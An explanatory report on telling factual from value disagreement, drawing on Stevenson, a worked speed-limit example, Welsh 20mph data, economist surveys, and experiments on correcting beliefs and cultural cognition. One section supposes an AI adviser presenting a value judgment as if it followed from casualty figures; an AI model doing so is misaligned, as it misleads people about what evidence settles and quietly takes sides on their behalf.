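# Separating factual disagreement from value disagreement in contested questions

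## What separates a factual disagreement from a value disagreement?

In a factual disagreement, people differ over what is, was, or will be true, or what would follow from an action. In a value disagreement, they differ over what matters, how much it matters, or which actions are permissible whatever their results. Disputes about what to do often contain both. Two people who argue about the death penalty may differ over whether it deters murder or over whether the state may execute anyone, and a listener who hears only "I'm for it" and "I'm against it" cannot tell which.

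Knowing whether a disagreement is about facts or values matters because the remedies differ. Evidence can, at least in principle, end a factual disagreement, such as one about deterrence, but it does much less for two people who already accept the same evidence and still want different things.

### Kinds of dispute

Doctors who disagree about the cause of an illness have a factual disagreement, and so do friends who disagree about the date they last met. Both examples come from the philosopher Charles Stevenson's *Facts and Values* (1963). Many later philosophers have started from his account.

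Factual disagreements include more than disputes about present facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) sorts the premises of arguments into five types: claims about present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. Forecasts and causal claims are also factual, since they concern how the world is or will be, even if nobody can check them for decades. Most arguments about strategy are factual too. The forum post *Four Types of Disagreement* puts disagreements between people who want the same result but differ on how to get it in a separate category, strategy, though its author grants that one could fairly call them factual.

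The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes an example of a value disagreement from Stevenson's 1944 book *Ethics and Language*. John's mother worries about the dangers of football and doesn't want him to play. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway.

People can hold the same position because of what they believe about the facts or because of what they value. In *Four Types of Disagreement*, Alice is a vegetarian and Bob isn't. If Bob eats meat because he believes that animals are not sentient, he and Alice have a factual disagreement, though a very hard one to resolve. If he grants that animals are sentient but thinks human convenience outweighs their suffering, they have a value disagreement.

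In a definitional disagreement, people differ over what a word covers. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, takes the classic case from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if the phrase means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everybody agrees where the man and the squirrel were at each moment. As a rough test for such cases, Chalmers asks whether the dispute would go away if the parties came to agree on the meaning of the key word.

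Agreeing on what a word means often does not end a dispute, because the argument over the word obscured another disagreement. For example, Alice and Bob quarrel over whether a plant-based meal from a big fast-food chain is "vegan". Even if they settle the word, they may still differ over whether to give money to a company that earns most of its profits from meat, which is a question about values or about what the purchase would cause. The question "Is a fetus a person?" has the same structure, with far more at stake. The choice of word can also matter in itself. As Chalmers points out, whether an act counts as "murder" in law or as "torture" in politics can make a grave difference to people, so a community may have good reason to argue about where the word applies.

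In a mixed dispute, the sides disagree about what to do and differ on both facts and values. In Stevenson's example of a wage negotiation, the union wants higher pay and the company does not want to give it. They may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen, how much the workers are suffering, and whether the company could pay more and still make a profit.

### Stevenson on belief and attitude

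Stevenson called factual disagreement "disagreement in belief" and value disagreement "disagreement in attitude". Two people disagree in belief when they hold incompatible beliefs and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other disfavours or favours less, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude unchanged. For Stevenson, an attitude is any disposition to be for or against something, even a preference for one restaurant over another.

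He also warned that a question about what people value is a factual question. If one person thinks most voters will favour a new tax and another thinks they won't, the two disagree in belief about other people's attitudes, even if neither has any view on the tax.

To show how a belief differs from a want, Stevenson imagined a chess expert who opens weakly against a novice. An onlooker wonders whether the expert thinks the move is strong or is being kind. The onlooker can't tell from one move, because a change in either the expert's beliefs about the opening or his desire to win could change the move, even if the other stayed the same.

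Stevenson thought that attitudes play the main role in an argument about what is right, in two ways. First, they determine which facts are relevant. In a wage dispute, if the company says that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this true but irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to wages now. Second, attitudes determine when the argument ends. Once the company comes to support the higher wage, the union stops arguing about living costs, even if the two sides never agreed about them.

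Attitudes still often depend on beliefs. A child who learns that a live coal burns stops wanting to touch it. So science can help resolve a dispute about values, but only indirectly, by changing beliefs that may then change attitudes. Two people could share every belief, reason without error, consider all the relevant evidence, and remain opposed because of temperament, early training or social status. Stevenson claimed only that this is possible, and would "not presume to say" how likely it is. Even so, Yale denied him tenure, apparently because *Ethics and Language* allowed that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution.

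Attitudes are not quite the same as values. Opposing a particular tax is an attitude, and it may rest entirely on a belief about what the tax would do, so two people with identical values can have opposing attitudes. At the end of his essay, Stevenson was interested in a narrower part of a dispute, the disagreement about what to do that is left when the sides accept the same facts. This report calls it the value remainder.

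Philosophers dispute whether moral convictions are beliefs. Cognitivists hold that they are, so "eating meat is wrong" is true or false, and two people who differ over it cannot both be right. Non-cognitivists such as Stevenson hold that a moral conviction consists at least partly of an attitude. In the 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report on in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, 69% of the 1,636 who answered this question accepted or leaned towards cognitivism and 21% non-cognitivism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Factual and value disagreements can be separated in practice without settling this dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that all camps can agree that moral disputes typically involve clashing desires and often stem from conflicting beliefs about non-moral matters, such as the consequences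 of an action. A cognitivist who thinks that value disagreements concern moral facts can still ask what would remain of a dispute if the sides agreed on all the non-moral facts.

### A town and its speed limit

Suppose a town is considering a lower speed limit, and everyone agrees that it would add 50,000 hours a year to drivers' total travel time. Ana expects the change to prevent 4 serious injuries a year and values preventing each one at 20,000 hours of travel time. She therefore puts the yearly benefit at 80,000 hours and supports the change. Ben expects it to prevent 1 serious injury a year and values preventing it at 10,000 hours, so he puts the yearly benefit at 10,000 hours and opposes the change.

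Both apply the same rule. They support the lower limit if

injuries prevented × hours each injury is worth > 50,000.

Each person's threshold is the number of injuries the limit must prevent before that person supports it. It equals the cost divided by what that person thinks preventing an injury is worth. Ana's threshold is 50,000 ÷ 20,000 = 2.5, and Ben's is 50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5. Neither threshold depends on a forecast of injuries. Now suppose Ana and Ben both accept the same forecast after reading a very good study.

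| Injuries prevented a year (agreed) | Benefit by Ana's values (hours) | Benefit by Ben's values (hours) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 10,000 | Both oppose |
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | Both oppose |
| 3 | 60,000 | 30,000 | Ana supports, Ben opposes |
| 4 | 80,000 | 40,000 | Ana supports, Ben opposes |
| 6 | 120,000 | 60,000 | Both support |

Agreeing on the facts ends the dispute if the figure is below 2.5 or above 5. Ana still counts an injury as worth twice what Ben does, but that difference no longer affects what they want the town to do. There is a value remainder only between 2.5 and 5, so finding out whether one exists requires knowing the facts as well as Ana's and Ben's values.

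If Ben's forecast is right, Ana changes sides. If Ana's is right, Ben still votes no, because 4 injuries at 10,000 hours each come to only 40,000 hours. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The number of injuries is a crux for both of them, but the number that would change Ben's vote is higher than either of them expects. Their disagreement therefore involves both facts and values. Ana would switch if she adopted either Ben's forecast or his valuation of an injury, while Ben would switch only if he adopted both of hers.

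The number of hours lost also matters. If the true figure were 100,000, the thresholds would double to 5 and 10. Agreeing on 6 injuries settles the matter at the lower figure, but at 100,000 hours it would leave Ana in favour and Ben against.

Some people have no threshold at all. Suppose a third resident, Carla, holds that the town has no right to slow down careful drivers on account of careless ones. No number of injuries prevented would change her mind. If the number is below 2.5 she and Ana both oppose the limit, for different reasons. At any number above that they are on opposite sides, and better evidence will not bring them together. (Some people who talk like Carla may just have a very high threshold. One way to find out is to ask them about 500 injuries.)

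The example skips what is often the hard part, getting Ana and Ben to accept the same number. Ben may doubt the injury figures because he hates driving slowly. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach. Cultural cognition is the thesis that people form beliefs about risks and other facts that fit the values of the groups they belong to. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep one's standing in a group. In these cases, people disagree about a fact partly because of their values or group membership. The disagreement is still factual, but evidence may do less to end it.

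### Real speed limits

Governments make trades like Ana and Ben's in practice. In 1987 the US federal government let states raise the limit on rural interstate roads from 55 to 65 mph. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimated that the states that did so saved about 125,000 hours of travel for each life lost. Speeds rose by only about 4%, but the researchers estimated that fatality rates rose by roughly 35%. Two people could accept all of these estimates and still disagree about whether the trade was good.

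In September 2023 Wales cut the default limit on restricted roads, mostly streets with lighting, from 30 to 20 mph, and part of the continuing argument over the change is factual. *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (Senedd Research, 2026) reports that casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 23.8% between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, against 5.2% in England, while Scotland saw a small rise. Transport for Wales, which monitors the policy, wants at least three years of collision data before anyone draws firm conclusions. *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped* (Peters, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the party Reform was calling for an end to the limit after a year in which 1,361 people were killed or seriously injured. That figure is compatible with the 23.8% fall because the two cover different periods, and the Senedd's count includes slight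 injuries and excludes faster roads.

The rest of the Welsh argument is about what the results are worth. Before the change, *20mph limit in Wales has economic dis-benefits, analysis finds* (Clark, 2022) reported that a conventional analysis put the cost of longer journeys at more than three times the combined benefits for safety, emissions, and walking and cycling. The government went ahead. The Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales)* includes hoped-for benefits that are hard to price, such as less loneliness and more contact between neighbours. Someone who accepts the three-to-one figure can still support the limit if they give such benefits more weight, or care less about a minute's delay, than the analysts did.

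### Why an AI needs the distinction

An AI that advises people on contested questions has to decide which to settle itself and which to escalate to a person or a collective body. Koçak and colleagues match each kind of disagreement to a remedy: data for disputed facts, critical tests for conflicting beliefs, translation for definitions, and negotiation or something like it for values. An AI can do much of the factual work, but how much of the rest it should escalate is a separate question. Some philosophers also doubt that facts and values can ever be separated as cleanly as they are in Ana's arithmetic.

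Suppose the invented town asks an AI whether to lower its limit. If strong evidence puts the number of injuries prevented at 1, the AI can report that figure, and Ana and Ben will agree without anyone having to decide what an injury is worth. If the AI left the whole question to them because their values differ, it would prolong an argument that the evidence could have ended. If the evidence points to 4, any recommendation requires a value judgment. The lower limit would take 50,000 hours of other people's time, so recommending for or against it means judging whether preventing a serious injury is worth more than 12,500 of those hours. If the AI presents either answer as though it followed from the casualty figures, it takes Ana's or Ben's side on a question those figures can't settle.

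## How much of a moral dispute is left once the facts are agreed?

Ana and Ben stop disagreeing about the speed limit if the agreed number of injuries is low enough or high enough. Some people think most real disputes are like this. They think people who seem to have different morals usually want much the same things and disagree about how to get them, so agreeing on the facts would end most disputes, or at least shrink them.

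The economist Milton Friedman took this view of economic policy in a 1953 essay. In the minimum wage debate, for example, he thought both sides wanted workers to earn a living wage but disagreed about whether a legal minimum would help. Stevenson was more cautious and claimed only that some disputes might continue after people agreed on every fact.

If Friedman was right, people should be willing to change their minds about a policy if they turn out to be wrong about its effects. Their views should also follow their estimates of what the policy would do, and correcting a false belief should change the views that depend on it. Researchers have tested all three predictions, and the results mostly go against the strong form of his claim, though less decisively than they first seem to.

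### Asking people what would change their minds

The simplest way to test whether a moral dispute would survive agreement on the facts is to ask people whether their view would change if their factual beliefs were wrong. In *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Ellsworth and Ross (1983) surveyed 500 residents of Northern California about the death penalty, with a response rate of 96%. They found that 58.8% supported it, 30.8% opposed it and 10.4% were undecided. Most respondents knew little about the factual questions and indicated that their attitude would stay the same if their beliefs about deterrence were wrong.

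Deterrence is not a crux for people who answer like this. Some of them support the death penalty because they believe murderers deserve to die. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* reports that Gallup polls found support among Americans at two-thirds in 1981 and 80% in 1994, and it attributes part of that support to this belief. Someone who supports executions only for that reason is like Carla on the speed limit, because no figure for murders prevented would change their mind. The same is true of an opponent who thinks the state may never execute anyone.

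Relying too heavily on the reasons people give would be a mistake, though. The Californians tended to endorse every reason that fitted their side. Ellsworth and Ross took this as a sign that the attitude isn't based on reasoned beliefs, and suggested that it may be an emotional expression of a person's ideological self-image. If they are right, people may not know which facts would change their minds.

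Hypothetical questions have other weaknesses. People can say "I'd still support it" without consequence. A supporter who tries to imagine that executions deter nobody may also rely on another factual belief, such as that an executed murderer can't kill again. The answer then looks like a pure value judgment, although it partly depends on that belief.

### Economists' estimates and economists' values

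Economists are a good group to test because they know the evidence and can put numbers on their beliefs. Victor Fuchs surveyed 50 leading health economists and found that they largely agreed about what determines people's health and health spending, but disagreed considerably about health policy. On a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split, their answers averaged 0.52 on the factual questions and 0.77 on policy. Their small factual differences did not seem to explain any of the policy differences.

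Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, then ran a more detailed survey at 40 leading American research universities. They received replies from 65 labour economists and 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending. Each economist rated policy proposals from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favor" and gave their best estimates of quantities such as how many teenage jobs a 10% rise in the minimum wage would destroy. Each also answered four questions about values, covering redistribution, efficiency versus equity, and individual versus social responsibility.

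The economists disagreed widely. Of the 13 proposals, only a higher petrol tax had at least 75% of respondents on one side. Their policy views correlated much more strongly with their values than with their estimates. The median correlation between values and policy views was 0.53 for labour economists and 0.35 for public economists, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Between estimates and policy views, it was only 0.18 and 0.13. Including only the estimates that should in theory matter for a given policy raised these figures only to 0.19 and 0.15.

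The results vary a lot by policy. The table gives the share of the variation in economists' policy views that a statistical model can account for using their estimates, their values, or both.

| Proposal | Estimates alone | Values alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 2.5% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Raise welfare payments to poor families (labour economists) | 3.7% | 47.1% | 51.3% |
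| Raise the petrol tax | 0.5% | 21.0% | 23.2% |
| End affirmative action | 19.7% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 17.8% | 18.6% | 31.3% |
| Fund schools from the state, not locally | 23.7% | 11.0% | 26.6% |

The minimum wage, Friedman's own example, is one of the worst cases for his theory. An economist's estimate of teenage job losses was almost no help in predicting whether that economist wanted a higher minimum. (A 1996 survey by Robert Whaples did find that labour economists who expected larger losses were less supportive, but he did not adjust for their values.) School funding fits his theory better. Economists who expected central funding to raise test scores were more likely to favour it, and their estimates predicted their views better than their values did.

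These figures may understate the role of facts. The samples were small, and the researchers chose which estimates to ask for. Economists also interpret some questions differently. Even the share of wealth that the richest 1% own depends on whether one counts pensions. The same fact can also lead people to opposite conclusions. If drivers buy much less petrol when the price rises, an economist who wants to raise revenue with little distortion has a reason to oppose a petrol tax, while one who wants less pollution has a reason to support it. Estimates of how drivers respond could therefore influence both economists' views without correlating with support overall.

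A deeper objection is that the "values" answers may reflect factual beliefs. Someone who thinks redistribution does great damage to the economy may, for that reason, say they care little about equality. This objection did not persuade Fuchs and colleagues, but they said they found it hard to devise a test to settle it.

Labour and public economists rated their support for more redistribution on a 100-point scale, then rated it again on the assumption that redistribution would not reduce efficiency. Average support rose from 56 to 69 among labour economists and from 53 to 71 among public economists, so beliefs about lost efficiency had been holding support down. But the economists disagreed about as much as before. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, went from 23 to 26 in one group and from 21 to 19 in the other.

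### What divides Democrats and Republicans on tax

Stantcheva (2021), in *Understanding Tax Policy*, studied the same question among the American public. She surveyed about 2,800 people on income tax and 2,400 on estate tax, the tax on what wealthy people leave at death. She measured how much of the gap between Democrats and Republicans each of their other beliefs and values could account for. The table gives her results for income tax, and its last column sorts them using this report's terms.

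| What Republicans were more likely to think | Share of the gap | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Government is less trustworthy and should do less | 23% | Mixed |
| Inequality is not a serious problem | 21% | Mixed |
| High earners are entitled to keep their income | 21% | Value |
| Tax cuts for high earners can benefit everyone | 8% | Factual |
| Higher taxes hurt the economy | 7% | Factual |
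| Unexplained | 18% | Unknown |

Stantcheva concluded that the parties' differences come from social preferences and views of government, rather than from different beliefs about economic costs. That seems right about economic costs, but whether the government would waste the money is also at least partly a factual question. Her measure of whether inequality is serious combines people's estimates of how much the top 1% receive with their opinion of whether this is a problem. Beliefs that are clearly factual account for 15% of the gap. Counting trust in government and views of inequality as factual too would raise the figure to 59%. The true share is probably between the two, but the survey cannot show where.

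Fairness played a larger part in the gap on estate tax. The belief that taxing parents is unfair accounted for 27% of it, and the belief that parents should be free to pass on wealth, even if children start life unequally, accounted for another 14%. The belief that higher taxes hurt the economy accounted for 4%.

These are correlations, and Stantcheva warns that people may pick up a policy view from their party and find the supporting beliefs afterwards. So she also ran an experiment in which randomly chosen respondents watched short educational videos. One explained how income tax can discourage work and other economic activity. It convinced more viewers that taxing high incomes hurts the economy, but did not change their support for progressive taxes. Another, which described the income distribution and how taxes can reduce inequality, raised that support by about 23% of the gap between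 the parties. A longer video that combined the two raised it by about 18% of the gap.

Both videos contained facts, so this result does not show that values mattered more than facts. The video on economic costs described possible effects without giving their size, so a viewer could accept all of it and still think the costs were small. The one on inequality gave figures for who earns what and argued that a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. The effects of the income tax videos on policy views did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, so both parties could change their views in the same direction and stay about as far apart.

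### Correcting one belief at a time

A more direct experiment is to correct a specific false belief and then measure people's views on the policy. Researchers have often used immigration because people get the numbers so wrong. In one study, Americans guessed on average that 28% of the population was born abroad, when the true figure was 12%.

*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments over 11 years. Typically, some respondents read that immigrants made up about 12 percent of the US population, according to the Census Bureau, and others did not. In one experiment, Sides wrote for the political science site Good Authority, estimates of the immigrant share fell by 6 percentage points among people who simply saw the correct figure and by 11 points among those who guessed before seeing it. But views about whether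 to admit more or fewer immigrants did not consistently change.

The early results pointed in opposite directions. In a 2016 version of the paper, Hopkins and colleagues give average answers on a scale from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). In 2006, people who only guessed averaged 3.51, while those who then saw the true figure averaged 3.74, so the correction seemed to make people more restrictive. In 2008, guessers averaged 3.83 and people who read the figure averaged 3.53. Two larger surveys in 2010, with 957 and 906 respondents, showed no clear effect when the researchers combined them. People who had overestimated the most did not respond differently from the rest, and figures for the respondent's own ZIP code made no discernible difference either.

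*Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* (Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave, 2026) reports an experiment on 1,019 Americans recruited online in January 2022, of whom 962 passed the attention checks. Everyone learned that 8.6% of white Americans received food stamps, a government benefit for buying food. A randomly chosen group also learned that the figure for Mexican immigrants was 15.15%. People who had guessed too high lowered their estimates, but neither their support for more immigration nor their support for food stamp funding changed detectably.

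The researchers suspected that people were changing their standards to keep their views. If you oppose immigration because too many immigrants use welfare, and you learn that fewer do than you thought, you can still oppose it by lowering the number you find acceptable. Among everyone who had overestimated, the share of Mexican immigrants they would allow to receive food stamps fell by 2.8 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. Among those with the largest overestimates, it fell from about 43% to 34%. Rovelo and colleagues had not planned this split and call the evidence suggestive. Another possible explanation is that people who have just read "15.15 percent" give lower answers to any question that asks for a percentage.

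In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested fact-checks of Donald Trump in two experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In the first, people read an article about Trump's claims of rising crime. Some versions added official figures showing that crime had fallen over the long term, and some also included a Trump aide's attack on those figures. The second, on the night of a debate, tested a correction about jobs in Michigan and Ohio. The corrections made beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters and even alongside the aide's attack, but had no measurable effect on attitudes towards Trump.

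This is weaker evidence about values than it may look, because the researchers measured support for a candidate, not views on crime or trade policy. A voter can have dozens of reasons for preferring a candidate, many of them factual, and losing one needn't change the vote.

Some corrections change policy views. Stantcheva cites an experiment by Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues in which people learned that only one household in 1,000 pays the estate tax, and support for it rose sharply. The size of the mistake probably explains much of the rise. In Stantcheva's own survey, respondents thought on average that 364 households in 1,000 paid the tax, and 30% felt that it had important direct effects on their lives. Someone who expects to pay a tax loses much of their reason to oppose it when they learn that almost nobody pays it.

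Views on immigration can also change when people learn something other than the number of immigrants. In *Does information change attitudes toward immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal, who contrast their results with those of Hopkins and colleagues, gave people information about immigrants' characteristics as well as their numbers. Attitudes towards immigrants improved, and policy preferences shifted among Republicans and people who had opposed immigration beforehand. *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (Dolan, 2020) reports that the effect lasted at least a month. *Immigration is Difficult* (2025) reports that informing voters about immigration policy itself made their views more favourable to immigration. The headcount experiments therefore don't show that opposition to immigration has nothing to do with facts, since it may depend on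 facts other than the number of immigrants.

### Why an unchanged view is hard to interpret

Suppose an experimenter convinced Ben and Carla that the town's lower speed limit would prevent 4 serious injuries a year, and both still opposed it. The experimenter would record the same result for both, even though Ben would support the limit if it prevented enough injuries, while Carla would oppose it no matter how many it prevented.

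Many of the corrections above may have been too small in this sense. In the food stamp experiment, the true figure for Mexican immigrants was still well above the figure for white Americans, so people who objected that immigrants use more welfare could still object. The researchers also counted only whether people wanted *more* immigration, so a person who moved from wanting much less immigration to wanting the present level would have counted as unchanged.

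Thresholds also make small effects hard to detect. In one of the 2010 immigration surveys, 957 people were split into four groups, or about 240 in each if the groups were equal. If a correction moved 3% of people past their threshold on a yes-or-no question, chance differences between groups of that size could easily hide the effect.

In other cases, a factual belief may be a result of someone's attitude rather than a reason for it. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people who dislike immigration may give high estimates of the number of immigrants because of that dislike. The estimates would then correlate with the attitude, but correcting them would not change it. People may also form such beliefs partly to fit in with their group, which would make the cause even harder to trace.

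A new factual objection can also replace the old one. Ben might accept a figure above his threshold but decide that the limit would also delay drivers far more than he had thought, and so still vote no without any change in his values. Some evidence suggests that this happens. Rovelo and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which information eased people's economic worries about immigration without changing their overall attitude, though they looked for a compensating rise in cultural worries among their own respondents and found none. In tax research, Kuziemko and colleagues found that information about inequality had only moderate effects on support for redistribution, because it also reduced people's trust in the government that would have to fix the problem.

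In a better experiment, researchers would ask people in advance what number would change their minds, give them credible evidence of a number past that point, and check whether their other beliefs had shifted in the meantime. They would also test people from both sides and measure how far apart their views were.

### Where the facts matter more

With those cautions, factual disagreement seems to account for little of the dispute over the death penalty, at least as far as deterrence goes, and little of the dispute among economists over the minimum wage and welfare payments. It seems to account for more of the disputes over school funding, retirement accounts, affirmative action and the estate tax.

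Facts may matter most when the sides share a goal and the fact bears directly on it. Nearly everyone wants children to do well on tests, so an estimate of how spending affects test scores strongly shapes opinions on school funding. An estimate of teenage job losses has less influence on opinions about the minimum wage, because the policy also moves money between employers, customers and workers, and people differ over how much that matters. Affirmative action falls in between. Economists who attributed more of the pay gap between men and women to discrimination were less willing to end affirmative action, even after the researchers adjusted for the economists' values.

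The size of the error matters too. People overestimated the number of immigrants by about a factor of two, and the number of households paying estate tax by a factor of several hundred. Correcting the estate tax error is more likely to move people past the threshold at which they would change their position.

Not every dispute fits on this scale. When Fuchs and colleagues asked public economists about replacing part of Social Security, the US state pension, with compulsory personal savings accounts, estimates and values together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their answers. The proposal was still vague at the time, so some of the disagreement may have arisen because the economists had different schemes in mind, rather than because they differed over facts or values.

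## Does group identity shape what people believe about facts?

Americans who doubt that gun bans reduce crime also tend to doubt that people are warming the climate. The two questions share almost no evidence, so evidence alone probably doesn't explain why people's answers to them are correlated. One possible explanation is cultural cognition, in which the values of people's groups shape their factual beliefs.

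There is good evidence for the modest claim that people read political data in favour of their own side. The best-known extension of this claim, that people who are good with numbers are the most biased, has mostly failed to replicate. It is also unclear how much of the bias comes from group loyalty, because other explanations predict much the same behaviour.

### The cultural theory of risk

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people notice dangers that support their preferred way of life and overlook dangers that threaten it. People who admire free enterprise play down pollution, because taking it seriously would justify restrictions on business. People who think business creates unjust inequality find it easy to believe that industry is harming everyone.

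Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is the extent to which people depend on one another and act together. "Grid" is the extent to which sex, age, rank and similar categories determine who may do what.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his collaborators turned these dimensions into survey scales. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, describes how respondents rate their agreement with a list of statements:

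| Scale | Dimension | A statement from one end | A statement from the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy–egalitarianism | Grid | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." |
| Individualism–communitarianism | Group | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." |

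Everyone gets one score on each scale. Earlier researchers used a separate scale for each worldview, so the same person could count as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, and the theory made no prediction about that person. Kahan's group mostly compares hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians, the two groups that clash over guns and the environment. Kahan illustrates the hierarchical individualist with a cowboy who resents outside interference but runs his ranch by strict rank.

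The scales measure some factual beliefs as well as values. One statement is that government regulations are almost always a waste of time and money, and another is that discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem. Both are partly factual. So when scores on these scales correlate with beliefs about guns or the climate, part of the correlation may be between one factual belief and another.

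Researchers also disagree about how much worldviews explain. Kahan and Donald Braman argued that people credit or dismiss evidence about guns according to their cultural values. In a reply, *Fact-free gun policy?*, Cook pointed out that their two worldview measures, even combined with race, religion, region and other background facts, explained only 8% of the variation in attitudes to gun control. People also seemed to judge each policy separately. In surveys from the late 1990s, 88% of Americans wanted childproof handguns but only about 37% wanted a general handgun ban, and most gun owners supported the milder measures.

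Cook's 8% figure is weaker evidence against the influence of worldview than it seems. It comes from a single yes-or-no question about police permits, and answers to one such question are so noisy that even an important influence would explain only a modest share of the variation. The question was also about a policy, not a fact. Still, the figure rules out any claim that a person's worldview settles what they think about guns.

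### Why a group would affect a belief

Douglas and Wildavsky thought that people hold certain beliefs about risk because those beliefs sustain their way of life. Many social scientists distrust this kind of explanation because it treats a society as though it had purposes of its own. Kahan looked for causes in individual psychology instead.

The main explanation Dan Kahan proposed is identity-protective cognition, the tendency to form beliefs that protect one's standing in a group. Suppose a rancher's friends all think climate change is a hoax. Being wrong about the climate does him no harm, because his opinion alone doesn't affect the climate or national policy. But if he disagrees with his friends, he may lose their trust and perhaps some business, so he is better off believing what they believe. When everyone reasons this way, though, the country may fail to deal with a real danger.

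Kahan's group proposed other mechanisms too. People may find experts more credible when the experts seem to share their values, more easily remember examples that fit their worldview, and judge evidence stronger when they like its conclusion.

Most facts never become markers of group identity. Americans don't split by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for example. The theory covers only the few facts that have become such markers.

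### Who counts as an expert

If people distrust their own judgment on a technical question, they can ask what the experts think. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) studied 1,500 American adults to test whether this avoids the influence of group identity.

Participants imagined that a friend was deciding whether to rely on a book about a disputed risk. The author had a doctorate from a major university, taught at another, and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read that he considered the risk well established, while others read that he considered the evidence unsettled. They then said whether he seemed to be an expert.

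In one study, whether people considered a scientist an expert depended heavily on his conclusion, even though his credentials stayed the same. When he called climate change an established risk, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarians to consider him an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to do so. The patterns were similar for nuclear waste and for laws on carrying concealed handguns.

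People who choose experts this way will also disagree about what most experts think. In *The Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan and Jenkins-Smith used the same survey to estimate that 72% of egalitarian communitarians believed most scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, compared with 16% of hierarchical individualists. So telling both groups to trust the scientists would not have led them to agree.

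### Science literacy and the climate

If people disagree about climate change because many of them don't understand the science, then people who know more science should agree more. In 2012, Kahan and six colleagues tested this prediction on 1,540 American adults, who answered questions about basic science and arithmetic and rated how serious a risk climate change posed.

People who scored higher were very slightly less worried on average, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused doubt. But the trend differed by group. Higher scores went with a little more concern among egalitarian communitarians and less concern among hierarchical individualists. The gap between the groups was widest among the people who understood the most science.

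The survey measured people only once, so it can't show that learning science makes people disagree more. People who know a lot of science may also read more about the climate, and if each group reads different sources, the best-read members will differ most. To test whether people use their skill in a biased way, the researchers needed to give everyone the same data.

### Skin cream and gun bans

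Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested 1,111 American adults in 2013 for *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. Some read about a trial of a new skin cream. They saw the numbers in the first two columns below and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. The last column, which participants did not see, gives the comparison they needed.

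| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

In this trial the cream did harm. About 3 users got better for every 1 who got worse, but among non-users the ratio was about 5 to 1. Most people's first impression is that the cream works, because far more users got better than got worse (223 against 75) and far more users than non-users got better (223 against 107). The first comparison leaves out what happens to people without the cream, and the second doesn't account for more than twice as many people using the cream as not using it.

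Other participants saw the same four numbers in a different story. The rows were cities that had banned concealed handguns and cities that hadn't, and the columns were cities where crime fell and cities where it rose. For each story, the researchers made a version with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer. Each participant saw one of the four versions.

Overall, 59% got the answer wrong. The researchers also gave everyone a nine-question test of numeracy, or skill with numbers and a readiness to use it. In the skin cream versions, 75% of those with roughly the top tenth of scores answered correctly, and politics made no meaningful difference. In the gun versions, only 57% of that group answered correctly, and politics made a large difference.

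For the gun versions, the next table shows the researchers' estimate of how much more likely a person with 7 correct answers on the numeracy test was to read the data correctly than a person with 3.

| Politics | What the data showed | Advantage of the more numerate person |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | The ban reduced crime | 32 points (± 20) |
| Conservative Republican | The ban increased crime | 21 points (± 16) |
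| Liberal Democrat | The ban increased crime | 11 points (± 20) |
| Conservative Republican | The ban reduced crime | 3 points (± 16) |

Numeracy clearly helped people read the data correctly only when the correct answer suited their politics, so politics divided the more numerate more than the less numerate. Among the less numerate, people were 25 percentage points more likely to read the data correctly when it favoured their side than when it went against them. The gap was 45 points among the more numerate.

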